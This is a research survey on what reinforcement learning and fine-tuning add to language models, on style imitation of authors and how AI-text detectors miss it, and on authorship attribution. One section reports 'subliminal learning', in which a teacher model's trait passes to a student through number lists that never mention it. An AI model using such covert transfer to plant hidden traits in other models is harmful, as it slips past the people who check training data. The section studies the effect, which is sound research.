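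Newer evidence from larger models comes mostly from reinforcement learning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that models' representations stayed largely the same during this training. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but had a significant role by the end. Both results are consistent with training that makes a small addition to a network and otherwise changes it little.

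### What a model can do in many attempts

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually uses mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check. This training clearly raises the share of problems a model solves on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether the base model, the model before this training, could already have solved the same problems with enough attempts.

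Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 20% of its attempts and the second in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% and the second never. Its average scores would be:

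| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 31% | 50% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The training looks like a big success when each model gets one attempt per problem. But with 256 attempts, the base model does almost twice as well as the trained model, because it occasionally solves problems that the trained model no longer can.

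Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this reversal in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematical benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the trained model solved almost nothing that the base model couldn't. Lucky guesses don't explain this. When the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one valid solution to 24 of them.

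Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on worked solutions by a stronger model, gave a different result. It raised the score no matter how many attempts the model was allowed. Distillation can show a model solutions it would hardly ever write, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward attempts the model makes.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that prolonged training with their method, ProRL, lets a model solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) then tested the released ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the ProRL researchers also worked on this study. Of 3,404 questions, the base model and the second ProRL model both solved 2,388. The base model alone solved another 175, and the ProRL model alone solved 48.

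ProRL's gains were mostly outside mathematics, and some tasks show that first-attempt accuracy can mislead about what training added. On hard puzzles about colouring a network, ProRL was right on the first attempt 96% of the time and the base model 12%, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On another version of the task, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts the researchers tried.

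### When is a solution new?

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to say that a base model can never solve a problem. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a capability as new only if the base model can't solve the problem with any number of attempts. Almost no capability meets this standard if it is read literally, because the model gives nearly every text some probability. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution.

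It makes more sense to count a solution as already there only if the model can reach it in a practical number of attempts. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will complete the solution about 35% of the time. Training has then put the solution within practical reach by making steps the model could already produce more likely.

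Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed something similar in a controlled setting in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small transformer to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then gave it puzzles and rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. The harder puzzles took too many steps to fit within a 256-token limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no puzzles in 1,024 attempts at each, while the model trained with rewards could solve such puzzles within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several steps into one valid shortcut.

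They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, which had to simplify logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved circuits that were too long for the token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at four levels of difficulty, each with 40 circuits. On seven of nine test circuits, it also correctly used a simplification that nobody had demonstrated and no training problem required. This is strong evidence for a new skill, but the base model already knew the individual steps and might have solved more of the circuits with a higher token limit.

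Pretraining also mattered in the letter puzzles, where the shortcuts didn't reliably develop unless it had included long runs of simplifying steps. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar dependence in mathematics. A model that had seen some two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. A model that had seen none made no progress, even though it could solve each part separately. This is in tension with a 2025 finding by Yuan and colleagues that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

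### Recent results on reinforcement learning

The token limit matters for ordinary models too. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores reflected whether the model finished its answer within the limit. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five (3.5%) held up when Yang checked them by resampling or reading the answers. However, distillation had already widened the range of problems these starting models could solve, which probably left less for reinforcement learning to add.

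Other results suggest that training does add new abilities, but that these are easy to miss. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems that a model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total number it could solve fell. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts and training samples eight attempts, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail, which leaves training with no signal to preserve the solution.

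The answer also depends on the starting point and the training method. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model and raised its scores with both 1 and 32 attempts. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mostly made existing solutions more reliable. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-weight model's score with 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its score with one attempt kept rising. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher to help with problems at the edge of a model's ability, which raised scores with 256 attempts in three model families. *KARL* (2026), a study of agents, found gains across the whole range of attempts, including solutions to problems the model hadn't solved before.

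Fine-tuning can strengthen existing abilities or add new ones. Reinforcement learning often makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), 29 problems seemed newly solvable after training, but the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning can also combine parts the model already has into new procedures.

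### A trait that passes through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers prompt a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train another model, the student, on the new numbers, which never mention cats. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and also showed it in a smaller Qwen model.

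In their experiments, the teacher and the student had to share a base model, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the shared weights are θ and the teacher's are θ + Δ, where Δ is a small training step that made the trait more likely. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the model's outputs for the number task. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is approximately

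s = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's is

Δ · s = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore can't point away from the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. Since Δ was a step towards the trait, a small step by the student will usually make the trait a little more likely too. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so this argument gives no reason to expect the trait to pass to it.

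The calculation applies to teachers that acquired their trait through training, but in the cat experiment the trait comes from a prompt. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites Blank and colleagues, who found that adding a single vector to the teacher's activations has nearly the same effect as the prompt. The student learns a vector that points in a similar direction.

Researchers still disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that as pretraining went on, transfer improved and the first numbers in the teacher's answers became less varied. The lists may therefore contain a statistical clue that people don't notice. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student can also pick up traits related to the teacher's. The teacher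 and student may not always need a shared origin, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding by Aden-Ali and colleagues that ordinary text can carry a trait between models with different architectures.

None of the three accounts fits this easily. The lists contain no statement about cats for the student to memorise, and a fondness for cats isn't part of any procedure for continuing numbers. Conditioning comes closest, because the prompt and the training have similar effects inside the network. But nothing in a list of numbers suggests that a cat lover wrote it. Defenders of the conditioning account could say that the numbers are evidence about the teacher's internal state, and that only a very similar model can use this evidence. The sources in that account would then no longer be writers the model learned about from its pretraining data.

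### Which findings separate the accounts

Several of these findings are compatible with all three accounts. Slow learning of new facts could mean that memories need repetition, that procedures need practice, or that a source needs a lot of evidence to outweigh its rivals. The quick return of an old ability also fits all three accounts, because under each one, pretraining can leave things in the weights that a model's current behaviour doesn't show. Higher scores at the first attempt could come from better recall, a more reliable procedure or a shift towards careful writers.

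The errors on known facts are more informative. Like emergent misalignment, they are evidence against a memory made of separate records, because in both cases training on a narrow set of examples changes answers to unrelated questions. They are less of a problem if many facts share the same weights.

Gekhman and colleagues' results also count against the strict conditioning account, though the model may already have stored some of the facts they classed as unknown. Facts that didn't exist when pretraining ended would make a cleaner test.

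The best evidence for skill is the work with logic circuits, because the model used a simplification on problems where it had no demonstrated solution to copy. It could already perform the individual steps but had to learn how to combine them.

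## How a model is made to write like a particular author

A program can check whether a model has simplified a logic circuit correctly, but there is no such check for whether a scene sounds like a particular novelist. Someone or something has to judge it, and the judges often disagree. The methods for producing the scene differ mainly in how deeply they change the model:

| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
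|---|---|---|
| Naming the author | Only the prompt | A name the model already links to a style |
| Giving samples | Only the prompt | A few passages by the author |
| Adding a style direction | The activations or the weights, by a fixed amount | Texts in two contrasting styles |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Small matrices added to the weights | Tens of thousands of tokens by the author |
| Reinforcement learning with a style score | The weights | A trained judge, a set of plots and text by the author |

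### A name or a few samples

A model can write a story in the style of Jane Austen on request only if pretraining linked her name to her way of writing. Most people's names have no such link, so anyone who wants a model to write like a colleague has to supply samples of the colleague's writing. Like a request by name, the samples don't change the weights. They change the model's activations as it processes them.

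Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, compared both kinds of prompt with LoRA. They used Llama 2 7B, now an old model, and ten authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. They trained a classifier to tell the ten authors apart, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The classifier assigned 26% of the generated texts to the intended author when the prompt gave only a name, 69% when it gave five excerpts of 256 tokens, and 68% when it gave ten. With LoRA, it assigned 88% to the intended author.

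When given only the author's name, the model wrote text that was closer to the author's vocabulary than when given ten writing samples, but much further from the author's sentence structure. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers gave the name to the chat version of the model and the samples to the original version. Training as an assistant may have given the chat version sentence habits that it kept even when given an author's name.

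### Adding a direction

Steering can push a model towards a style without any examples in the prompt. The steering vector can come from contrasting two styles, as the persona vectors described earlier came from contrasting two instructions.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, did the same with weights. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on answers in one style and another copy on answers in the opposite style, then added the difference to a third set of weights:

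θ_new = θ + λ(θ₊ − θ₋)

In one example, the two fine-tuned copies used 1.60 and 1.94 syllables per word. Changing λ produced one answer between them, at 1.76, and others outside that range, at 1.12 and 2.31. Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset doesn't allow this kind of adjustment.

These experiments used general styles, such as length, difficulty, politeness and sentiment. A novelist's style has no opposite, so finding its direction would require something like plain rewrites of her pages for comparison. If the rewrites kept her characters and places, the difference would mostly reflect her style. A contrast with other people's novels would also reflect her subject matter.

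### Training on the author's works

Liu, Diddee and Ippolito also varied how much of each author's text they used for LoRA:

| Training tokens per author | Texts the classifier assigned to the intended author |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 11% |
| 28,000 | 44% |
| 56,000 | 81% |
| 80,000 | 88% |

Training on 4,000 tokens did no better than guessing, and much worse than putting five excerpts in a prompt. Training takes much more text than prompting, at least with these settings, perhaps because each step changes the weights so little. Even the full 80,000 tokens are less than one ordinary novel.

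The loss on unseen books by the same authors changed far less than the classifier's results, falling by only about 0.06 nats per token between the smallest and largest training sets. Small shifts in each token's probability evidently add up to a recognisable style over a page.

### Rewarding resemblance

In reinforcement learning, the reward can be a score for how closely the model's story resembles the author's prose. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy, using one novel by each.

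They first trained the judge, using 978 books by 489 authors. It learned to score a pair of passages 1 if they came from different books by the same author, and 0 if they came from different authors writing on the same broad subject, such as adventure stories. Scores of only 0 or 1 would give a half-successful imitation little credit, so they also made intermediate cases by having a language model rewrite some of the sentences. Two passages by the same author, each with 30% of its sentences rewritten, had a target score of 0.7.

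They then trained a story writer with 8 billion weights. It had already learned to write complete stories from 80,000 machine-written examples and from imitations of the four novels. For each prompt it wrote 16 stories, and each story earned a reward:

r = 0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness

The style score came from comparing the story with a passage from the author's novel, a second language model graded the content, and a simple rule checked the length and the ending. Training then favoured stories that scored above the average for their group of 16.

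On plots withheld from training, the tuned models scored far higher than larger models that hadn't had this training. The scale runs from 0, typical of a low-scoring pair by different authors, to 1, typical of a high-scoring pair by the same author:

| Author | Tuned model (8 billion weights) | Best untuned model (120 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Mark Twain | 0.96 | 0.66 |
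| Thomas Hardy | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Charles Dickens | 0.81 | 0.37 |

However, these scores came from the same judge that was used to train the models. If that judge gives higher scores for period vocabulary or a typical opening, training will produce more of both, and the scores will rise whether or not a reader would recognize Twain's style. Liu, Bahja and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may still respond to words and subject matter, and that their small set of plots can encourage repeated structures such as similar openings. A judge that was not used in training would provide a better test.

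Their penalty for moving away from the starting model was also tiny, with β = 0.0005. In Korbak and colleagues' formula, scoring 0.01 higher than another story then multiplies a story's relative probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million. At the theoretical optimum, the starting model would have almost no influence on which stories remained likely, so this training is hard to describe as a mild reweighting of writers the model already knew.

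### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran the largest test with human judges, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, and had them imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, along with sample passages. They also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, with a separate model for each author.

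The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then saw pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They chose which excerpt was closer to the author's style and which was better written. No writer judged their own work.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI text with probability p, the ratio is therefore (p/(1 − p))², and a ratio of 8.16 means that they chose it about 74% of the time. Converted in this way, the results are:

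| Judges and question | Chose the AI text: prompting | Chose the AI text: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' judgment on both questions. Before fine-tuning, general readers saw no difference in style between the prompted models and the human imitators, and they preferred the models' prose. The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. When they judged style under prompting, their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.10 for general readers.

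*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a version of the experiment with 131 lay judges, and includes both lay and expert judges' explanations of their choices. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow, while the experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. A fluent passage that captures little of the author's style could therefore satisfy lay judges but disappoint experts.

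The model competed against talented writers who were also imitating the author. A win for the model shows that it came closer to the author's writing than they did, but not that readers would mistake its text for the author's own.

The amount of training text made almost no difference to how often readers preferred the fine-tuned model. The researchers put the total cost at $25 to $276 per author, assuming $25 per million tokens for training plus $3 for generation. That implies 0.9 to 11 million tokens per author, so even the smallest training set was about ten times the size of the largest in the LoRA experiment. The benefit of more text may level off somewhere between those two sizes, though the studies used different models and judges.

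### People who are not famous

A model prompted to write like a famous novelist can draw on whatever it stored about her during pretraining. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested models on imitating 400 everyday writers of emails, news articles, Reddit posts and blogs. The researchers gave each model five samples of a writer's work and a summary of another text by the same writer, then asked it for a new version of that text in the writer's style.

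Four automatic judges scored the results. A verification model compared the imitation with the real text, and an attribution model counted as right if the intended author was in its top five. A third method checked whether the text was closer to the intended author's profile than to other authors' profiles, using features such as word categories and syntax. The fourth was GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text. In a follow-up on a subset of the texts, the average scores for three models were:

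| Kind of text | Verification: same author | Attribution: in the top five | Feature profile: closer to the author | GPTZero: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 96% | 90% | 60% | 9% |
| Emails | 95% | 69% | 72% | 37% |
| Reddit posts | 68% | 35% | 72% | 11% |
| Blogs | 19% | 44% | 83% | 9% |

The blog imitations scored as well on feature profiles as the bloggers' own texts, which scored 82%. However, the verification model rejected most of the imitations, and GPTZero flagged nearly all of them as AI-generated. For news articles, verification was almost perfect but the profile score was the lowest. A researcher who used only one of these tests could report success or failure, depending on the test.

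Some of the high scores have little to do with style. When Gemini 2.0 Flash received only the summary of a news article and no samples, the verification model accepted 94% of its articles, and the attribution model put the right journalist in its top five out of 50 for 88%. Guessing would give 10%. Each journalist probably covers a regular beat, so an article's subject can reveal who wrote it. Adding samples raised the figures only to 97% and 92%. Samples mattered more for blogs, where they raised attribution from 20% to 44%.

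Scores hardly changed between two and ten samples. Choosing samples on the same topic as the target text lowered attribution for emails from 69% to 36%, possibly because a narrow selection shows less of a writer's range.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested newer models in December 2025 and January 2026. They picked 100 Amazon reviewers whose reviews were unusually consistent in style. Each of six models read three of a person's reviews and wrote a new one about a product category the three didn't cover.

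A model trained on Reddit users' posts turned every review into a list of numbers, and the researchers measured the distance between the lists. Reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and reviews by different people 0.37. An imitation counted as a success if its distance was below 0.265, the value that best separated the two groups. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

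Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler prompt, its 200 reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples, or nearly four per review. Adding an instruction not to copy reduced the number only to 690. When Gupta and Ishihara split each person's six real reviews into two halves, they found just 58 identical sentences between the halves across all 100 people.

Reviewers whose own reviews differed more from one another were harder to imitate, and this relationship was clear for five of the six models. The correlations ranged from about 0.37 for Grok to 0.66 for Gemini. How much a person's style differed from everyone else's didn't predict how well any model imitated them. Part of the first result may be built into the measure, because no text can be close to several samples that are far apart. The second result is surprising because one might expect an eccentric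 style to be either easy to caricature or hard to capture.

### Imitations and AI detectors

Unlike the other judges, AI detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, regardless of whose style it imitates. Commercial detectors do well on ordinary AI text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the detector Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text that had been run through tools meant to disguise it.

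AI-written text is harder to detect when the model imitates a particular person. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI collected five passages by each of 99 bloggers, novelists and scientists, all from before ChatGPT's release. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read the five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, which gave 297 imitations. Each model then wrote about the same topic as each of its imitations from a plain request with no samples, so a difference in topic couldn't explain a difference in detection.

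According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, the three detectors missed at most 0.7% of the plain passages but an average of 13% of the imitations:

| Detector | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed | Human passages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 11% | 24% | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 18% | 29% | 3.8% |

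For fiction, the detectors missed only 1 to 5%. That fits the earlier study of literary authors, in which Pangram caught 97% of the prompted excerpts. Pangram caught 3% of the excerpts from fine-tuned models, and GPTZero caught none of them. Epoch AI didn't test fine-tuned models, so its results don't show whether newer versions of the detectors are better at catching those models' writing.

Passing one judge is therefore a poor predictor of passing the others. The prompted literary excerpts satisfied general readers on style but failed with trained writers and detectors, while the fine-tuned ones did well with all three. GPT-4o's news imitations passed the verification model 95% of the time, yet GPTZero classified fewer than one in a thousand as human writing. Gemini's reviews measured closer to the author than the other models' did, but a simple search for repeated sentences was enough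 to detect them.

### What a fine-tuned model has stored

A model fine-tuned on an author's work could succeed in writing like her because it learned her phrases, her subject matter or how she constructs her prose. It could also succeed because it lost the style it had acquired as an assistant.

Even a small LoRA adapter has room for 80,000 tokens, so it could store phrases from the training text. Searching the output for runs of words from that text can reveal copying, but some overlap is acceptable because authors repeat themselves. Most of the models in the review study reused the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers themselves did. An imitation with no familiar phrases may be missing part of the style. Long copied passages are unlikely to explain the readers' preference in the literary study, because the researchers screened them out.

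To limit what the model learned about subject matter, Liu, Diddee and Ippolito left people's names out of the loss during training. They then tested the models with prompts designed to produce names. For P. G. Wodehouse, the share of names that came from the training books fell from 50% to 23%, and the share of texts the classifier recognised fell from 100% to 90%. For Jane Austen, recognition fell from 100% to 76%. The researchers call the effect on style minimal, but the 24-point drop for Austen suggests that the classifier had been relying partly on names. It could also have used other content that masking names doesn't remove, such as carriages and country houses.

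The literary study used a stricter control, giving the models and the human imitators the same detailed description of what each excerpt should contain. The model's advantage must therefore come mostly from how it wrote. This suggests habits of construction, such as sentence rhythm and the choice of what to leave out, but the result is also consistent with the fourth explanation.

Fine-tuning removed some of the features of AI prose that experienced readers dislike. When the models were only prompted, the density of clichés and similar features accounted for about 16% of the link between how detectable a text was as AI-written and how much trained writers disliked it. After fine-tuning, it accounted for about 1%, which was indistinguishable from zero. A model fine-tuned on any good fiction might also lose its clichés, and judges might then find its prose closer to every novelist's.

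The fall in loss gives a rough test of whether fine-tuning only selected a writer the model already knew. On held-out books, loss fell by an average of 0.073 nats per token across the ten authors, and by as much as 0.146 for one from the 18th century. Over a 256-token excerpt, that is about 19 and 37 nats. Selecting one writer in a billion can save at most 21 nats, so selection could account for the average but not for the 18th-century author. If the original model is slow to recognise an old style, though, some of the 37 nats would come from faster recognition rather than anything newly learned.

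An experiment with the novelist who has eight published books could separate these explanations. Four models would write the same new scenes from the same summaries: one fine-tuned on her books, one on a novelist with similar settings and characters, one on a mixture of good fiction, and the original model with several of her chapters in its prompt. If the first model beats the second, her subject matter isn't enough to explain its success. If it beats the third, losing the assistant's style isn't enough to explain it either. If it beats the fourth, the weights hold something about her prose that the original model couldn't infer from the chapters in its prompt. Published studies mostly make only the last comparison.

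## How an author is identified by comparing texts

Most attribution methods compare an unsigned text with samples of each candidate's writing. Researchers made such comparisons long before language models existed. The main difficulty, then as now, is separating an author's habits from her subject matter.

### Counting small words

The classic case is *The Federalist*, a series of 77 newspaper essays from 1787 and 1788. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote them anonymously to urge New York to ratify the American Constitution, and Hamilton and Madison later made conflicting claims about who wrote 12 of them. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to settle the dispute with statistics. Sentence length did not distinguish the two men, since Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59.

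They counted words instead. They avoided words like "war", whose frequency depends on an essay's topic, and preferred function words such as "by", "to" and "upon", which writers need for any subject. The best single clue was "upon". Hamilton used it about 3 times per 1,000 words, and Madison about once per 6,000.

The simplest model of word counts is the Poisson distribution, in which a word with an expected count of λ occurs k times with probability e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!. In a 2,000-word essay, the expected count of "upon" is about 6 for Hamilton and 1/3 for Madison. The probability that the word never appears is then e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.25% for Hamilton and e^(−1/3) ≈ 72% for Madison, so its absence favours Madison by about 290 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, this ratio is multiplied by the prior odds from historical evidence to give the updated odds that Madison, rather than Hamilton, wrote the essay.

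The Poisson model assumes that a writer always uses a word at the same rate. Mosteller and Wallace also used the negative binomial distribution, which lets the rate vary from one piece of writing to another. It puts the probability of no "upon" at

P(0) = (1 + λ/κ)^(−κ)

where a smaller κ means a less consistent writer. For Hamilton's "upon" they estimated κ = 4.2 from blocks of about 200 words. If that value holds for a whole essay, the probability that he never uses the word rises to about 2.4%, and the odds fall from 290 to 1 to about 30 to 1.

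In a separate analysis, they scored each essay with a weighted sum of word rates. They chose the words and weights using about half of the papers of known authorship, then tested the scores on the other half, because words chosen to separate one set of papers usually separate the next set less well. They concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed essays. According to Time, the odds that he wrote the least certain one were 80 to 1.

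### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 John Burrows proposed a simpler measure, called Delta, that can compare a text with many candidates at once. For a text T, a candidate A and the n most frequent words in a collection,

Δ(T, A) = (1/n) Σᵢ |zᵢ(T) − zᵢ(A)|, where zᵢ = (fᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

Here fᵢ is the frequency of word i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that frequency across the collection. The candidate with the smallest Delta is the best match. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives all 150 of Burrows's words equal weight, although some are far more common than others. If the standard deviation is 10 per 1,000 words for "the" and 0.8 for "upon", a difference of 5 per 1,000 in "the" adds 0.5 to the sum, while a difference of 2 in "upon" adds 2.5.

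According to Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, Evert and colleagues later proposed that Delta succeeds because authors differ in their overall pattern of overused and underused words, and that the size of any one deviation matters less. Forensic linguists make a similar argument about phrases. Twelve expressions, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", linked the Unabomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writings because few people use all twelve, although each is common.

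Delta always finds a closest candidate, even when the real author isn't on the list.

### One model for each author

A language model can replace the list of words. A researcher trains a separate model on each candidate's writing, measures each model's loss on the disputed text, and chooses the candidate whose model has the lowest loss.

In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Jane Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. The researchers trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch, each on 643,041 tokens by a single author, and held out one of that author's books. They stopped training when the loss reached 3.0, so that every model fitted its own author about equally well. They repeated this ten times with new random selections. Each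 time, the model trained on an author predicted that author's unseen book better than any other model did.

These models had no pretraining, so they had no other writers to select from, and they couldn't have memorized the new book because it wasn't in their training data. Whatever helped them predict it came from the author's other books. This may have included subject matter, since a model trained on Melville will assign a higher probability to words about ships.

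The fifteenth *Oz* book is a harder test because both candidate authors wrote about the same setting. The publisher originally credited it to Baum, who created the series, but scholars now attribute it to Thompson, who continued it. Stropkay and colleagues trained a model on each writer's undisputed *Oz* books, and Thompson's model had the lower loss on the disputed one. Each model also did better than the other on a non-Oz book by the author it was trained on.

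To find out what the models relied on, the researchers trained new models on altered texts. Models trained on only the content words reliably distinguished six of the eight authors, and those trained on only the function words reliably distinguished five. When the researchers replaced every word with its part of speech, the models reliably distinguished three.

The same approach works with fine-tuning. In *ALMs*, Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2024) fine-tuned a pretrained model for each candidate author. They reached 70% accuracy with 40 tokens of a blog post, but needed 400 tokens of a news article to do the same. *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models* (2025), a later version of the study, found that content words carry more information about authorship than function words. This challenges a long-standing assumption in the field, although some of that information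 may be about topic. Mosteller and Wallace avoided content words for that reason.

### Why 30 nats are not odds of e³⁰

Suppose an unsigned page of 500 tokens is by either the novelist with eight published books or one rival. The model trained on her books has a loss of 3.10 nats per token on the page, and the rival's model has a loss of 3.16. The difference over the whole page is 0.06 × 500 = 30 nats, so the page is e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times more probable under her model. If both writers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in her favour seem to be ten trillion to one.

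The 30 nats would be the correct weight of evidence if each model described its novelist's writing exactly. Correlation between tokens would not matter then, because each token's probability is already conditioned on the earlier tokens. But the models are approximations, and their errors are correlated too. If the page is set in a hospital and one novelist's model happens to give medical words a higher probability than the other does, that model gains a little on "nurse", "ward" and "chart", although all three follow from one choice by the writer. Suppose the gains and losses come in blocks of ten tokens that rise and fall together. The page then contains about 50 independent pieces of evidence instead of 500, and the 30 nats should count as only about 3.

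Topic can take away most of what remains. If her books are set in hospitals and the rival's are not, her model might lead by an average of 24 nats on hospital pages, whichever of the two wrote them. Only 6 of the 30 nats would then be evidence about the author, and the correlation would reduce those to 0.6:

| Assumption | Evidence for the novelist | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both models are exact | 30 nats | 10 trillion to 1 |
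| Errors come in blocks of ten tokens | 3 nats | 20 to 1 |
| The hospital setting also accounts for 24 nats | 0.6 nats | 1.8 to 1 |

The 10 and the 24 are invented, and nobody could work out the real figures from the page alone. Running both models on many pages by the two novelists, preferably on the same subjects, would show how often a lead of 30 nats points to the right one. Mosteller and Wallace used the second half of their papers in much the same way. One model may also predict all kinds of text better than the other. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) describes a correction that adjusts each model's score by its average on a separate set of texts.

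Even well-calibrated odds between two candidates don't show that either of them wrote the page. When the candidates are language models, a test can reject them all. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) compares a model's loss on a text with its entropy, the average loss expected on text the model generates. If the model generated the text, the two should get closer as the text gets longer, so a large gap is evidence that it didn't. The test requires access to the candidate model, and no one has a comparably exact model of a human novelist.

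### Language models as the authors

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, use likelihood to identify which family of language models wrote a text. Their method, ATLAS, starts from one pretrained model and trains a small LoRA-based adaptation for each of five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. Each adaptation learns only to predict its own family's text. Competing methods include classifiers, which learn directly to tell the families apart.

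The researchers trained on the oldest of four versions in each family and on four kinds of text, such as news and product reviews. They then tested the methods on newer versions, on patents and questions from Stack Exchange, and on both changes together. Guessing would be right 20% of the time:

| Test texts | ATLAS | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions and kinds of text | 99.7% | 99.6% |
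| New kinds of text | 98.0% | 95.3% |
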